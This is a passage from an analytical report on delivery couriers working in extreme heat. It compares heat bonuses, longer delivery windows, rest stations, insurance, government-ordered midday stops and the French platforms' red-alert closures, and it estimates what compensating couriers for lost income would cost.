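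Lu, Ge and Mao defined heat waves by the American weather service's "dangerous" and "extremely dangerous" heat levels. During heat waves, couriers worked 6% longer and delivered 9.1% more orders an hour. Delays increased by 21.8%, partly because the extra orders were scattered across the city. Hourly earnings rose by 8.6%, or about 1 yuan, half the price of a bottle of mineral water.

The article stresses that pay rose by less than workload (8.6% against 9.1%) because the platform penalised late deliveries, but that gap is small. A clearer finding is that couriers were paid nothing extra for working in dangerous heat. They earned more because they delivered more meals an hour, at roughly the usual rate per meal.

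Lu, Ge and Mao then compare the extra earnings over the two months, 545 yuan, with the estimated health costs for a courier with insurance, 501 yuan. The difference is 44 yuan, or about 6 dollars. A courier without insurance could face health costs of 11,204 yuan. Both the earnings and health cost estimates are rough. The earnings figure adds a yuan for every working hour on all 62 days, as if the heat wave lasted the whole time. The health costs come from earlier medical research, not from these couriers' own bills.

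In Rotman Insights Hub's *The climate cost of convenience*, Lu argues that platforms should raise their fees in extreme weather, which would reduce orders while still increasing couriers' earnings. Delivery fees in China already rise in the heat, but Zhang and colleagues estimate the increase at only 5.8% above 40 °C, or 0.19 yuan an order, and orders still rose. A fee high enough to hold orders down would also drive away poorer customers first. In every year of the Chinese data, low-income users increased their orders on hot days by less than high-income users did, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason. Some of those low-income customers need delivery to avoid dangerous heat themselves.

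### More time for each order

Chinese couriers work against a countdown that starts when the customer places the order. On 13 August 2026 Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD Food Delivery said they would introduce a "red-light pause" in Beijing, which extends the delivery window by the time a courier spends at traffic lights, according to *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The companies also promised longer windows in severe weather and on difficult roads.

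These are the companies' own announcements. Zhai Zhongguo, a courier in Tianjin, told Xinhua that in heavy rain an order with a 30-minute window gets about 50 minutes, which is the closest thing to confirmation. Another Tianjin courier also spoke about rain, but no courier in Xinhua's report describes a longer window on a hot day.

Longer deadlines should make riding safer, because couriers have less reason to speed or run red lights. Their effect on heat exposure depends on how the dispatch software uses the extra time. If a courier is carrying four meals and a fifth would reach its customer 40 minutes after it was ordered, software with a 30-minute window counts that order as 10 minutes late and will probably assign it to someone else. With a 50-minute window, the order counts as on time, and the software may assign it to the loaded courier, who is already heading that way. The courier's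 exposure per meal falls, but total exposure may not, since the platform can fill the time saved with more orders. Zhai says that his hours and number of orders stay largely the same even in extreme weather.

Late fines matter more in heat because delays are more common. In the 2015 data, fewer than one order in five was late at around 20 °C and more than one in four at 35 °C, so couriers lose the most to a fixed schedule of fines on the hottest days. Meituan has since moved to a points system, but the industry still has penalties for lateness. When Typhoon Dolphin reached Suzhou in August 2026, local authorities urged the major platforms to waive penalties and deductions for weather delays.

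In June 2026, the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna went further than the Chinese announcements with a provision for deliveries by pedal and electric-assist bicycle (Regione Emilia-Romagna, 2026). Whoever organises the work must account for heat risk when calculating delivery times and maximum distances, and must change the algorithm if necessary. The distance requirement matters most for heat, because a shorter maximum distance limits how long each ride lasts, while a longer delivery window does not.

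### Compulsory breaks and places to take them

Rest is the only area where the Chinese authorities have given platforms an instruction. According to Xinhua, rules from 2024 require platforms to prompt couriers to take a break when they reach a limit on continuous order-taking or daily hours, and then to stop sending them orders for a set period. Whether the rules have any effect in summer depends on where those limits are set.

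A 12-hour log-off like Meituan's would not affect Zhai, who works about nine and a half hours a day. He logs on at 8 in the morning, stops for lunch around 1, returns at 3:30 and finishes at about 8 in the evening. His long break covers the early afternoon, but he works through most of the lunch peak, when heat adds the most orders. Under the four-hour limit on continuous work in China's voluntary national standard, he would have to stop for 20 minutes at noon if he had been carrying orders all morning. The break would protect him at a useful time, but he would lose working time in the busiest part of his day.

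Some Chinese cities have built places for outdoor workers to rest. Tianjin has more than 5,700 union-run stations where they can get water, charge a phone or escape the heat. Hangzhou, where about 110,000 couriers are active each week, had 3,025 by the end of 2024, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's vulnerable outdoor workers face extreme heat*.

Many couriers don't use the rest stations. Yu Kun, a sociologist in Zhengzhou who worked as a courier in the summer of 2024 and interviewed many others, told Dialogue Earth that couriers were reluctant to go into rest stations, banks or underground stations because they felt conspicuous in their bright uniforms. They also wanted to be ready for the next order, so they cooled off on their bikes, under a tree if they could find one. Zhai says back-to-back orders leave him little chance to look for a station. Stations only help if the dispatch software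 leaves couriers time to use them. Yu thinks platforms should adjust delivery times, order volumes and delivery range themselves, since they can already monitor how long and how far each courier rides.

Another weakness of leaving rest to couriers' judgement is that most of those Yu interviewed did not connect high temperatures with heat stroke, heart attacks or strokes. The experienced ones believed they tolerated heat better than others. Lu had the same impression from talking with couriers.

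### Allowances and insurance

China has required heat pay for workers since 2012, under national measures on preventing heatstroke. Employers must adjust the length and intensity of work in high heat, supply protective equipment and pay an allowance. Provinces set the amount. Dialogue Earth reports a range of 8 to 24 yuan per working day, with most provinces between 10 and 13, and a monthly rate of 300 yuan in Shanghai and Guangdong. The allowance counts as pay, and employers may not substitute cooling products for it.

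Couriers often fall outside this system because they work through subcontractors or as freelancers. Zhou Zhenbo, who delivers for Meituan in Nanchang, told Xinhua that he gets no high-temperature allowance, although he can earn extra at peak times and receives shopping coupons for items such as cooling sleeves. Zhai's station in Tianjin provides heat-relief supplies but no cash. The rules forbid giving employees such substitutes for the allowance.

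The platforms have announced different weather payments. Meituan says it pays a subsidy on each order in high temperatures. Taobao Flash Shopping offers payments that depend on temperature and rainfall. JD Food Delivery pays some of its couriers 300 yuan a month for heat, while others get extra only for deliveries in heavy rain. Zhou, who rides for Meituan, reports no allowance, so either the subsidy does not reach everyone or he does not count a small payment per order as an allowance.

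Most provinces now set a heat allowance of 10 to 13 yuan a day, which is more than couriers' extra earnings from the heat in 2015. Lu, Ge and Mao put those earnings at an extra yuan an hour, or 8.8 yuan for an average working day. JD's 300 yuan a month would come to 600 yuan over July and August, enough to cover the 501 yuan that Lu, Ge and Mao estimate as an insured courier's added health costs, at 2015 prices.

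Insurance changes a courier's finances far more than the allowances do. Lu, Ge and Mao estimate that an uninsured courier's bill is 22 times an insured courier's. Meituan says it has covered couriers' heat-related medical expenses since 1 June 2026, and Taobao Flash Shopping offers active couriers free heatstroke insurance. Like the allowances, insurance pays for some of the harm but doesn't directly reduce couriers' time in the heat. It could do so indirectly, because a platform that pays the hospital bills has a reason to keep couriers out of hospital, provided that its engineers include those bills in the dispatch system's objective along with late deliveries.

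### Grab's surcharge and Glovo's bonus

Outside China, two platforms introduced heat payments and withdrew them within days. On 6 July 2022 Grab, a Singaporean company that runs motorcycle taxis and deliveries, began charging customers in Vietnam extra whenever the temperature reached 35 °C. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City the fee was 5,000 dong (21 US cents) for a ride or food delivery and 3,000 dong for an express parcel, according to Nguyen and Chandran's *Heatwave bonus for Asia's food delivery drivers*. Grab stopped collecting it the next day.

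The surcharge ran into trouble over where the money went. Nguyen and Chandran describe a post in a drivers' Facebook group which said that only 3,600 of the 5,000 dong reached the driver. VietnamPlus' *Grab stops collecting hot weather surcharge* reports Grab's explanation that its system could not automatically set the surcharge aside and pass all of it on after tax. Grab said it had since transferred the full sum to drivers. The consumer authority told the company to explain every fee clearly before charging it, according to Anh Minh (2022) in *Grab says it canceled heatwave surcharge*. None of this concerned drivers' health, and the surcharge might have survived if it had been paid out correctly.

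Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform, suspended its heat bonus for Italian couriers over health concerns. In early July 2025, during a heat wave across much of Italy, it had told couriers that it would add a percentage to their pay for each delivery made in high temperatures. According to the union confederation Cgil, as reported in L'Unione Sarda's *“Hot bonus”, Glovo backtracks*, the bonus was 2% between 32 and 36 °C, 4% between 36 and 40 °C and 8% above 40 °C. Kazmin and Ricozzi (2025), in *Glovo pauses ‘heat bonuses’ for Italian food delivery workers after backlash*, give 6% for the middle range. On a delivery worth 4 euros, Cgil's figures come to 8, 16 and 32 cents. Couriers would have received the money in mid-September, although Glovo described it as help with buying water, sunscreen and rehydration salts.

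Cgil replied that no compensation could justify working in extreme danger and that Glovo should stop deliveries in such heat. Glovo called the bonus a compensatory measure and denied that it was an incentive. After meeting with another union, Felsa Cisl, Glovo suspended the scheme on 3 July and agreed to discuss it further.

The bonus rose with air temperature alone, so it would have been twice as large on a dry day at 37 °C as on a humid day at 33 °C, even when the humid day was more dangerous.

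Glovo replaced the percentages with fixed sums, and a court in Milan then had to decide whether these were bonuses too. According to the court's order of 18 August (Tribunale di Milano, 2025), Glovo was paying 10 cents per delivery towards water when the temperature was 32 °C or higher, 50 cents a day for mineral salts, and a one-off 5 euros for a bottle. A workers' safety representative for Palermo and Trapani had brought the case and wanted water distribution points in every district. The judge thought that too burdensome for the company and kept the payment per delivery, reasoning that couriers need more water the more they exert themselves. He held that a small sum that does not rise with the temperature does not reward or encourage work in the heat.

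He found Glovo's amount and threshold inadequate, and ordered it to pay 30 cents for every delivery at 25 °C or above and to give each courier a peaked cap, sunglasses, sun cream, a thermal bottle and salts. He started from official guidance that outdoor workers need about a litre of water an hour from 25 °C. A chilled half-litre bottle costs about 1 euro, and couriers in the area made about two deliveries an hour in the daytime and four or five in the evening.

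Paying by the delivery gives couriers less money for water in the daytime than in the evening, when they need less water. A litre an hour costs 2 euros. At 30 cents a delivery, a courier gets 60 cents an hour in the daytime, less than a third of that cost, and between 1.20 and 1.50 euros in the evening, up to three quarters of it. A flat sum per hour online would have avoided this, although it would also have paid couriers for logging on in the heat.

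Glovo later asked the court to go back to 10 cents and 32 °C. In its December judgment, Tribunale di Milano (2025) rejected that request as inadmissible because the company had not appealed the August order in time. It also ordered Glovo to consult the safety representative on when to suspend deliveries because of dangerous weather.

### Whether a bonus buys more exposure

The unions objected that Glovo's scheme paid couriers to take risks. A payment per delivery can draw out people who would have stayed at home, and it gives those already working a reason to take one more order. Glovo strengthened these incentives by paying the most above 40 °C. According to DTiNews, Grab had said that its surcharge would encourage drivers to work at a time when growing numbers were refusing to.

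Glovo's bonuses were probably too small to change many people's minds, but ordinary pricing can be a much stronger incentive. In *Delivery Workers Face Rising Weather Risks* (Gupta, 2026), Al Hafiz Mohamed Abdalla, an e-bike courier in Vancouver, says a delivery that pays 3 dollars on a dry day can pay 6 in heavy rain, when fewer people are willing to ride. That is a 100% increase without an announced weather bonus, compared with 8% at Glovo's top step. A platform that drops its heat bonus but keeps raising pay whenever couriers are scarce still pays people to go out in bad conditions.

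Gupta also reports on a University of Victoria study in which researchers interviewed 50 couriers in 2022 and 2023. They found that financial pressure could keep couriers riding through dangerous weather even when they feared injury. One Toronto courier described falling onto a snowy road after hitting an opening car door. The interviews dealt mainly with cold, rain and ice, so the findings apply to heat only by analogy. They help explain how the pressure works, but 50 interviews can't establish how common it is. Anelyse Weiler, a co-author, says unpaid waiting is one source of the pressure. British Columbia has since introduced a minimum wage for app workers, now 21.89 dollars an hour, but it covers only the time between accepting an order and completing it. After an hour of unpaid waiting, a courier finds it hard to refuse an order, whatever the weather.

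The same evidence supports the reply to the unions. If couriers ride because they need the money, taking away a bonus leaves them in the same heat with less pay. Couriers in Rome said as much in the summer of 2025, when the region banned outdoor work in the early afternoon on high-risk days. Kamran Khan, who was helping to support a family of 14 in Pakistan, told the New York Times that he was making 25 to 30 euros a day, about half his usual income, and wanted to work despite the heat (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *When it's too hot to deliver*, 2025). In Palermo, where no such ban applied, one courier who said "We never stop" had ridden in temperatures of about 37 °C.

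AssoDelivery, the Italian platforms' association, renewed its heat guidelines in 2026 with contributions towards water, salts and bottles. Mixer Planet's *AssoDelivery, più misure a tutela dei rider contro il caldo* (2026) reports that the association maintains couriers may refuse or break off deliveries without penalty. The Milan judge had already considered this argument and called such freedom a "mera astrazione" (mere abstraction) for people whose piece rates barely support them and their families. That seems right for someone in Khan's position, but a student who delivers for pocket money is free to refuse, and a higher rate gives them a real incentive to work.

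Higher pay could in principle shorten some couriers' days. A courier who needs 50 euros must make 13 deliveries at 4 euros each but only 9 at 6 euros. But the couriers studied by Lu, Ge and Mao worked 6% longer in heat waves, when they also earned more per hour. This doesn't settle how pay affects working hours, because there were also more orders and the platform relied on its existing couriers to deliver them.

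It is therefore hard to set the size of a bonus per delivery. A bonus too small to draw more couriers into the heat hardly compensates those who ride anyway, and one large enough to compensate them will draw others out. A hard limit on minutes in the heat removes much of this difficulty, since no bonus can then lead a courier to exceed it. However, the limit also reduces the courier's earnings. If a courier earns 3 euros a delivery and the limit cuts a hot afternoon from six deliveries to three, the courier loses 9 euros, and an 8% bonus on the remaining three deliveries returns 72 cents.

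The platform would have to pay the difference itself. If three such afternoons fell in a week in which the courier delivered 90 orders, a charge of 30 cents on every order would cover the 27 euros. Italian unions have been asking for something similar. Before a strike on 15 July, Andrea Bacchin of the union Nidil Cgil called for measures that protect couriers' health without reducing their wages, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *15 July delivery riders strike in Milan and Bologna*. Another union, USB Lavoro Privato, described couriers' current choice in the title of its July 2026 strike call, *Morire di caldo o morire di fame*, "to die of heat or die of hunger". It wants Italy to recognise couriers as employees. Just Eat has begun to hire its Italian couriers as employees, while many other platforms still pay by the delivery.

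## Stopping deliveries in dangerous heat

Unlike a heat bonus, a heat stop doesn't let riders earn more by working in dangerous heat. It is also the easiest safety limit to program, because the app takes no orders in the affected area during the stop, so the dispatch system has nothing to assign. It is harder to decide when to stop deliveries, for how long, and who bears the lost income.

### France's red alert

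On 8 July 2026 Uber Eats and Deliveroo, the two leading food-delivery platforms in France, said they would close their apps from 14:00 to 18:00 in any *département* (an administrative district) under a red heat alert. Six days earlier the labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, had asked platforms for concrete measures to protect couriers, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Uber Eats et Deliveroo suspendront les livraisons* (2026). Because the national weather service, Météo-France, issues the alert, the companies can't adjust the trigger, and anyone can look up whether it applies.

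No part of mainland France was on red alert that day, although Bordeaux had reached 40.7 °C the day before, according to the AFP report *Uber Eats, Deliveroo say they will give French drivers a break* (eNCA, 2026). A city this hot can stay below red because Météo-France designed the alert for the whole population, including older people who can't cool down at night. Météo-France compares three-day averages of day and night temperatures with thresholds for each département, which in Paris are 31 °C by day and 21 °C by night. Forecasters reserve red for heatwaves that are exceptionally long, intense or widespread.

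Dry heat can endanger a courier even when the wet-bulb temperature is 23 °C. If the air temperature is 40.7 °C and the globe temperature is 55 °C, the wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT), a heat index, is 31.2 °C. That is above the international standard's limit for continuous work, even at light effort. By that standard, nobody should cycle all afternoon in such heat, but couriers in Bordeaux were still working.

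Parts of France went on red heatwave alert two days after the promise. According to *Canicule et santé* (2026), a heatwave bulletin from the national health agency, Santé publique France, 37 départements with 39% of the mainland population were on red at some point between 10 and 15 July. 24matins' *Canicule : Uber Eats et Deliveroo suspendent les livraisons l’après-midi* (2026) lists eight départements in western France on red for Friday 10 July and 24, including Paris, for Saturday. It says the two platforms would suspend afternoon deliveries that weekend. A headline in Sortiraparis' *Heatwave* (2026) also says they were suspending deliveries in the Paris region on Saturday.

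The trigger was met, and the press expected the platforms to act on it, but that is weaker evidence than a record of the apps closing. 24matins published its article the evening before Saturday's stop, so it doesn't describe what couriers saw on their phones at 14:00 or whether they moved to a smaller platform that stayed open.

The promise came too late for the worst of the summer's heat. Santé publique France counted a record 72 départements, home to 77% of the population, on red alert between 21 and 28 June, in a heatwave more intense than that of August 2003. Had the promise been in force, a courier in an affected département could have had up to 32 hours of closure. In the Paris region, the July alert began at noon on the 11th and can have led to at most five stops, totalling 20 hours. The heat returned to the south-east on 29 July, and about a quarter of the population had at least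 one day on orange alert, the level below red. The promise did not apply because Santé publique France recorded no red alert up to 3 August.

A rule tied to the red heat alert wouldn't have applied in Paris in most years. Martel (2026) recounts in *Île-de-France en vigilance rouge* that Météo-France created the red level in 2004 and first used it in June 2019. The Paris region has had red alerts in four months since then: July 2019, July 2025, June 2026 and July 2026.

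### What a stop on orange would add

Santé publique France's July figures give some idea of how much harm heat causes at alert levels below red. They show heat illness (heat stroke, dehydration and low blood sodium) as a share of all cases seen by hospital emergency departments and SOS Médecins, a service whose doctors make urgent home visits.

| Alert level, 3 to 23 July 2026 | Share of emergency department visits | Share of SOS Médecins cases |
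|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.54% | 0.48% |
| Yellow | 0.70% | 0.96% |
| Orange | 0.96% | 1.45% |
| Red | 1.16% | 2.05% |

About two thirds of the increase in illness from green to red had already occurred at orange (68% for emergency departments, 62% for SOS Médecins). Illness rises steadily through the levels, much as injuries at American workplaces do with the heat index, and there is no jump at red that would justify waiting until then to protect workers.

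These figures cover everyone, and more than half of the emergency patients were 75 or older. The SOS Médecins column is a better guide to couriers, since more than half of its patients were under 45. Neither column measures the risk of riding for hours in the sun, which probably rises sooner because couriers' muscles also produce heat.

An orange trigger would cover far more people than a red one. The entire mainland population had at least one day on orange or red between 4 and 22 July, and about 61% lived in places that reached orange but never red. Couriers there got phone notifications and advice to drink water, which Uber Eats sends on both orange and red.

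A French decree in force since July 2025 requires employers to adapt work to the heat, starting at the yellow alert level rather than red, and to provide at least three litres of water per person a day where there is no running water. The left-wing party La France insoumise (2026) objects that the decree sets no maximum working temperature. The decree does not apply to Uber Eats and Deliveroo, 24matins notes, because their couriers are self-employed.

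Temperature limits also don't account for air pollution. Several French regions had ozone pollution during the July heatwave, and in the Paris region ozone exceeded 180 micrograms per cubic metre, the level at which authorities must inform the public. Ozone forms in sunlight, so it tends to be worst on hot afternoons, and a person cycling hard inhales more of it. *They migrated to New York for work* (Garza and Khafagy, 2026) describes a courier in the city riding through wildfire smoke on a sweltering July afternoon this year. A trigger that combined heat and air quality would catch days that a heat alert alone misses.

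### Why the French stop begins at 14:00

Uber Eats said it chose the hours to balance couriers' safety, which it called the priority, against the effect on revenue. Starting at 14:00 avoids disrupting lunch deliveries. Most orders come in between 12:00 and 14:00, according to 24matins, and in Chinese cities heat also adds the most orders at lunchtime.

A four-hour stop can therefore prevent less riding than a two-hour one. Suppose a courier delivers six orders between 12:00 and 14:00 and four between 14:00 and 18:00, each taking 20 minutes. Closing the app for the afternoon prevents 80 minutes of riding in the heat. Closing it over lunch prevents 120 minutes, but the courier and the platform lose two more orders.

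The later hours are defensible because air temperature usually peaks in the late afternoon. In mid-July, the sun in Paris is highest just before 14:00, so sunlight is about as strong at noon as at 15:50, but the air is cooler at noon. A stop from 12:00 to 18:00 would cover both the strong sun and the hottest air. Under the platforms' version, couriers return to the street at 18:00, when the air may still be close to its maximum temperature.

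Fabian Tosolini of Union-Indépendants, a union for self-employed workers, supports the stop but also wants smaller delivery areas and lighter orders between 12:00 and 14:00. Both changes would reduce couriers' exposure to heat while letting them keep earning. The union has asked for similar changes for years. In a July 2025 statement published by its parent confederation, CFDT (2025), it called for shorter trips, exceptional bonuses, an end to double and triple orders, and no account deactivations for weather delays. It said the big platforms had acted on none of these.

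Deliveroo told AFP in July 2026 that it had reduced its delivery areas, which would at least partly meet one of the demands, but it gave no distances. The demand for single orders might work against the others, since a courier who carries two meals in the same direction rides less per meal. A single-order limit makes more sense as a way to reduce weight and effort than to reduce time in the heat.

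### Orders from governments in Cyprus, Italy and Greece

Bolt, an Estonian platform, suspended deliveries by bicycle, scooter and motorcycle in Cyprus over the lunch hours, from 12:00 to 16:00, on 22 July 2026. SigmaLive's *Η Bolt αναστέλλει προσωρινά τις διανομές με δίκυκλα λόγω καύσωνα* (2026) reports that Bolt was complying with emergency measures that the authorities issued after an orange weather warning. Orange is one level below the warning at which the French platforms promised to stop, although the two countries define their colours differently.

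Bolt kept delivering by car and warned customers that they might wait longer. The software needs one filter to remove two-wheeled vehicles from the list of available couriers. Customers who can't safely go out still get food, and drivers can use air conditioning, but riders without a car lose the work, some of which goes to people who own one. As with the French platforms, the evidence is the company's announcement.

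Italy's Lazio region, which includes Rome, ordered construction workers and delivery riders to stop work between 12:30 and 16:00. On 24 June 2026, an AFP reporter found couriers hurrying around the city during those hours. According to the AFP report, published by eNCA as *'You have to work'* (2026), the order was widely flouted and the delivery apps did not tell customers about any restriction.

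That day Rome was one of 16 Italian cities under red alert, with a high of 35 °C. Two weeks later, Bordeaux reached 40.7 °C without a red alert. The two countries define red alerts differently, so a platform that promised to close whenever one was issued would protect its couriers very differently in Italy and France.

The order named delivery riders, many of whom are self-employed, whereas the French decree leaves them out. It failed because customers could still place orders and couriers could still accept them. The union confederation Cgil estimates that Rome has about 1,000 riders, and inspectors enforcing the order in the street would have to find each of them. Enforcing it in the apps would be easier because inspectors would only have to check a handful of companies, which they could do by trying to place an order at 13:00.

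Italian regional heat orders have generally relied on article 650 of the criminal code, which punishes anyone who ignores a lawful order with up to three months' detention or a fine of up to 206 euros. In recent heatwaves, Greece's labour ministry has named days, based on the forecast, when outdoor manual work, including food delivery, must stop from 12:00 to 17:00. Employers who disobey face a larger fine of 2,000 euros per worker.

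If a courier would deliver six orders during a stop and each earns the platform 4 euros, ignoring the stop gains the platform 24 euros per courier. A fine of 2,000 euros outweighs this gain if the chance of getting caught is above 1.2%. A fine of 206 euros, even if the platform had to pay it, would need a chance of nearly 12%. A stop that depends on occasional fines therefore works like a penalty in the objective, which a busy enough afternoon can outweigh. Closing the app makes the stop a hard constraint.

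### Fixed midday bans in the Gulf

The Gulf states forbid outdoor work at midday for the whole summer, so these bans don't depend on a daily forecast. In the United Arab Emirates the ban runs from 12:30 to 15:00 between 15 June and 15 September, with fines of 5,000 dirhams (about 1,360 dollars) per worker, up to 50,000 dirhams. Qatar's runs from 10:00 to 15:30 between 1 June and 15 September. Since 2021 Qatar has also required outdoor work to stop at any hour and in any month when WBGT exceeds 32.1 °C.

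Qatar and the Emirates treat couriers differently. In 2022 Qatar told delivery companies to use cars instead of motorcycles during the banned hours. Bolt made the same switch in Cyprus. The Emirates let motorcycle deliveries continue and have set up thousands of air-conditioned rest stations for riders. The Emirati labour ministry has reported compliance above 99% among the workplaces it inspects, but that figure doesn't measure how safe riders are, because the ban doesn't stop their deliveries.

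Some evidence from Qatar suggests a health benefit. The International Labour Organization, which worked with the government on the 2021 rules, reported that Red Crescent clinics treated fewer than half as many workers for heat illness that summer as in the summer before. The drop can't all be attributed to the longer midday ban, because the rules also introduced health checks and risk assessments, and the pandemic had disrupted work and clinic visits in 2020. Most of the workers concerned were on building sites.

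A fixed seasonal ban is simple to program and inspect, and couriers can plan around it. But it stops work on milder days, which in a French or Italian summer would include many afternoons that pose little danger. It also misses heatwaves outside its dates. Qatar's rule covers these by stopping work above a wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT) of 32.1 °C, but only in extreme conditions, since that threshold is 2.1 °C above the international ceiling for continuous light work.

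The table compares how much of the French lunch peak, from 12:00 to 14:00, each set of hours would cover.

| Rule | What starts the stop | Hours | Lunch peak covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats and Deliveroo, France | Red heat alert | 14:00–18:00 | None |
| Bolt, Cyprus | Official measures after an orange warning | 12:00–16:00 | 2 hours |
| Lazio, Italy | Regional heat order | 12:30–16:00 | 1.5 hours |
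| Greece | Ministry order for named days | 12:00–17:00 | 2 hours |
| Qatar | Summer dates, or WBGT above 32.1 °C | 10:00–15:30 | 2 hours |
| United Arab Emirates | Summer dates; motorcycle deliveries continue | 12:30–15:00 | 1.5 hours |

The only stop in the table whose hours the platforms chose for themselves is also the only one that misses lunch entirely.

### Paid breaks instead of a stop

Since July 2025, South Korea has required employers to give workers at least 20 minutes' rest in every two hours when the apparent temperature, which combines heat and humidity, reaches 33 °C. The US workplace safety regulator proposed a similar rule in the summer of 2024. It would require employers to provide water and rest areas from a heat index of 80 °F (27 °C), and a paid 15-minute break every two hours from 90 °F (32 °C). The regulator finished public hearings in July 2025 but had not issued a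 final rule by then.

Breaks cost little, so governments can require them at much lower temperatures than a stop. The American draft's higher trigger is 90 °F, the temperature at which injuries started to rise faster in Alahmad and colleagues' study. That trigger would apply on many days when no government would consider the heat dangerous enough to close a whole trade.

Short breaks alone don't lower the body's workload by much. Based on WHO and WMO figures for riding and rest, the Korean break of 20 minutes in two hours lowers average effort from 300 watts to 269, and the American break of 15 minutes lowers it to 277. By interpolation between the international limits for light and moderate work, the Korean break raises the safe WBGT by about 0.5 °C and the American one by about 0.4 °C. Resting for half the time would raise it three to four times as much. Short breaks also give people time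 to drink and notice early symptoms, which this calculation doesn't include.

Most couriers would get neither break. The Korean rule covers employees, and most Korean couriers are self-employed. The American rule wouldn't apply to app couriers either, because companies classify them as independent contractors (Grist, 2024). A dispatch system could easily give them either break by withholding offers for 15 or 20 minutes, as the Chinese national standard recommends after four hours of continuous work. But the break would be unpaid unless the platform paid for it separately.

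### Stops at the platform's discretion

DoorDash spokesperson Julian Crowley told Grist in 2024 that, under its severe weather protocol, the company monitors conditions in real time, sends couriers alerts, and may temporarily adjust or suspend operations in an affected area. It can also switch to customer pick-up only, so restaurants can keep selling while couriers stay off the road. Grubhub says it will pause orders in a market if the temperature becomes "dangerously high", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Delivery drivers face extreme heat amidst inability to pause orders*. Neither company gives a temperature threshold in these statements.

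DoorDash hasn't published a threshold, so couriers can't tell what it considers too hot or whether it has followed its protocol. The best available evidence is its record of shutdowns. Mother Jones' *What It’s Like Being a Delivery App Driver During a Heat Wave* (2023) reports that DoorDash said in August 2023 it had shut down operations three times in the previous two months, but never because of extreme heat. It shut down in Denver because of hail, and in Mayfield, Kentucky, and Montpelier, Vermont, because of heavy rain and flooding.

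That summer, Phoenix, Arizona, had 31 days in a row at 110 °F (43 °C) or more. If DoorDash had a heat threshold for stopping deliveries then, those temperatures did not reach it. The company may have tightened its practice since, but when it described the practice to Grist a year later, it still did not mention a temperature.

It is easier for a company to close for a storm than for a heatwave. Hail and floods damage cars and block roads, so deliveries fail anyway, and closing costs the company little. In a heatwave the roads are open and orders rise. Josh Wood, a New York courier since 2016, told Grist that demand is highest whenever the city advises people to stay at home. A platform that decides for itself when heat is too dangerous therefore gives up its busiest hours each time it stops deliveries.

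Both companies also rely on couriers' freedom to stop. Crowley said that couriers who feel unsafe or too hot "can and should stop immediately", and Grubhub says its couriers can decline orders without penalty. Ligia Guallpa, who directs the nonprofit behind the New York couriers' group Los Deliveristas Unidos, says that workers who take time off after an injury often lose hours or find their accounts deactivated. Crowley denied this for DoorDash. Even if he is right, lost pay matters more than the risk of deactivation, for the same reason that the Milan judge called the freedom to refuse a mere abstraction.

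Indian platforms have gone furthest in providing equipment. Telangana Today's *As mercury soars, platforms step up measures to protect delivery workers* (2026) describes their response to temperatures well above 40 °C. Amazon runs 100 air-conditioned rest stops that rivals' couriers may also use, and Zomato has arranged more than 5,000 rest points with restaurants and other companies. Swiggy hands out vests that it says can lower body temperature by 6 to 7 °C for a few hours when soaked in water. That figure can only refer to the temperature at the skin or under the vest, since a drop that large in core temperature would be dangerous hypothermia. Evaporative vests also work less well in humid air, when couriers need them most. None of the companies quoted mentions suspending deliveries at any temperature.

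### The courier's lost income

The main objection to heat stops comes from the workers they are meant to protect. Ludovic Rioux of the French union CGT told AFP that the platforms' decision made vulnerable workers even more vulnerable because nothing replaced their income. When AFP asked Uber Eats about compensation, the company said it had chosen the hours to limit the effect on revenue.

The lost income is large for these couriers. Omer Iliaz, a 22-year-old in Rome, told AFP that he earns 30 to 70 euros for a ten-hour day. If his earnings were spread evenly, a stop from 12:30 to 16:00 would cost him about 10 to 25 euros, over a third of the day's income. The true loss is probably higher because the stop covers much of lunchtime. Kamran Khan lost about half of his day's income under the same region's ban in 2025.

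According to La Maison des Livreurs, an organisation that supports couriers, some 130,000 people are registered as working for meal-delivery apps in France, 98% of them born abroad and 64% undocumented. Ville de Paris' *Livreurs de repas des plateformes numériques* presents a study by the city's planning agency, published on 30 November 2026, which confirms their precarious position. Undocumented couriers can't easily replace lost income with another job or complain to an inspector, so they are the most likely to keep riding if one app closes and another stays open.

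French building workers receive part of their pay when extreme heat stops work, but a courier whose app closes in the same heat gets nothing. In June 2026, at Farandou's urging, several prefects (the state's representatives in the départements) halted building sites during the hottest hours under red alert, according to Batiweb's *Canicule : plusieurs préfets arrêtent les chantiers*. Construction companies pay into a shared fund that reimburses most of the wages they pay during bad-weather stoppages. The fund has covered heatwaves since 2024, and workers receive three quarters of their hourly pay for most of the lost time.

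Unions and cities have proposed ways to pay couriers for time lost to heat. In late June, Paris asked the platforms for a minimum payment whenever the weather forces couriers to slow down or stop. Cgil wants Rome's riders to have contracts under which they could be paid even if they don't work in the hottest hours. A minimum hourly rate alone won't cover those hours. New York's minimum pay for app couriers depends on the time they spend on trips or waiting for orders in the app, so they earn nothing while the app is closed.

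A rough calculation suggests that compensating couriers for the French stop would be cheap. Suppose a courier earns 8 euros an hour in the quiet afternoon, so a four-hour stop would cost them 32 euros, and delivers 5,000 orders a year.

| Trigger, summer 2026 | Most stops per courier | Compensation per courier | Charge per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert, Paris region, July only | 5 | 160 euros | 3 cents |
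| Red alert, June and July | 13 | 416 euros | 8 cents |
| Orange or red alert, June and July | 34 | 1,088 euros | 22 cents |

The day counts are upper limits, because few départements were on alert for the entire period. Stopping deliveries on every orange day of an exceptionally hot summer would cost customers about 22 cents an order, spread across the year. Lunchtime stops would cost more, because those hours are worth more.

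The payment must not reward couriers for being on the street, as the heat bonus does. A platform could pay each courier their average earnings for the same hours over the previous four weeks, so nobody would have a reason to log in on a hot day just to qualify. This would also work for couriers who use several apps, because each platform would replace only what it normally pays them.

Compensation would be harder to get to undocumented couriers. Many rent someone else's account, and the money would go to the account holder, who may not pass it on. Platforms could reduce this loss only by helping these couriers get their own accounts, which depends mostly on immigration law.

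Having to pay compensation each time it stops deliveries also gives a platform a new reason to set the threshold high or keep it vague, as DoorDash has done without paying anything. The French promise is less vulnerable to this because Météo-France decides when the alert turns red. The two platforms can still withdraw the promise, because no law obliges them to keep it.

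## Amazon's proposed limit on repeated movements

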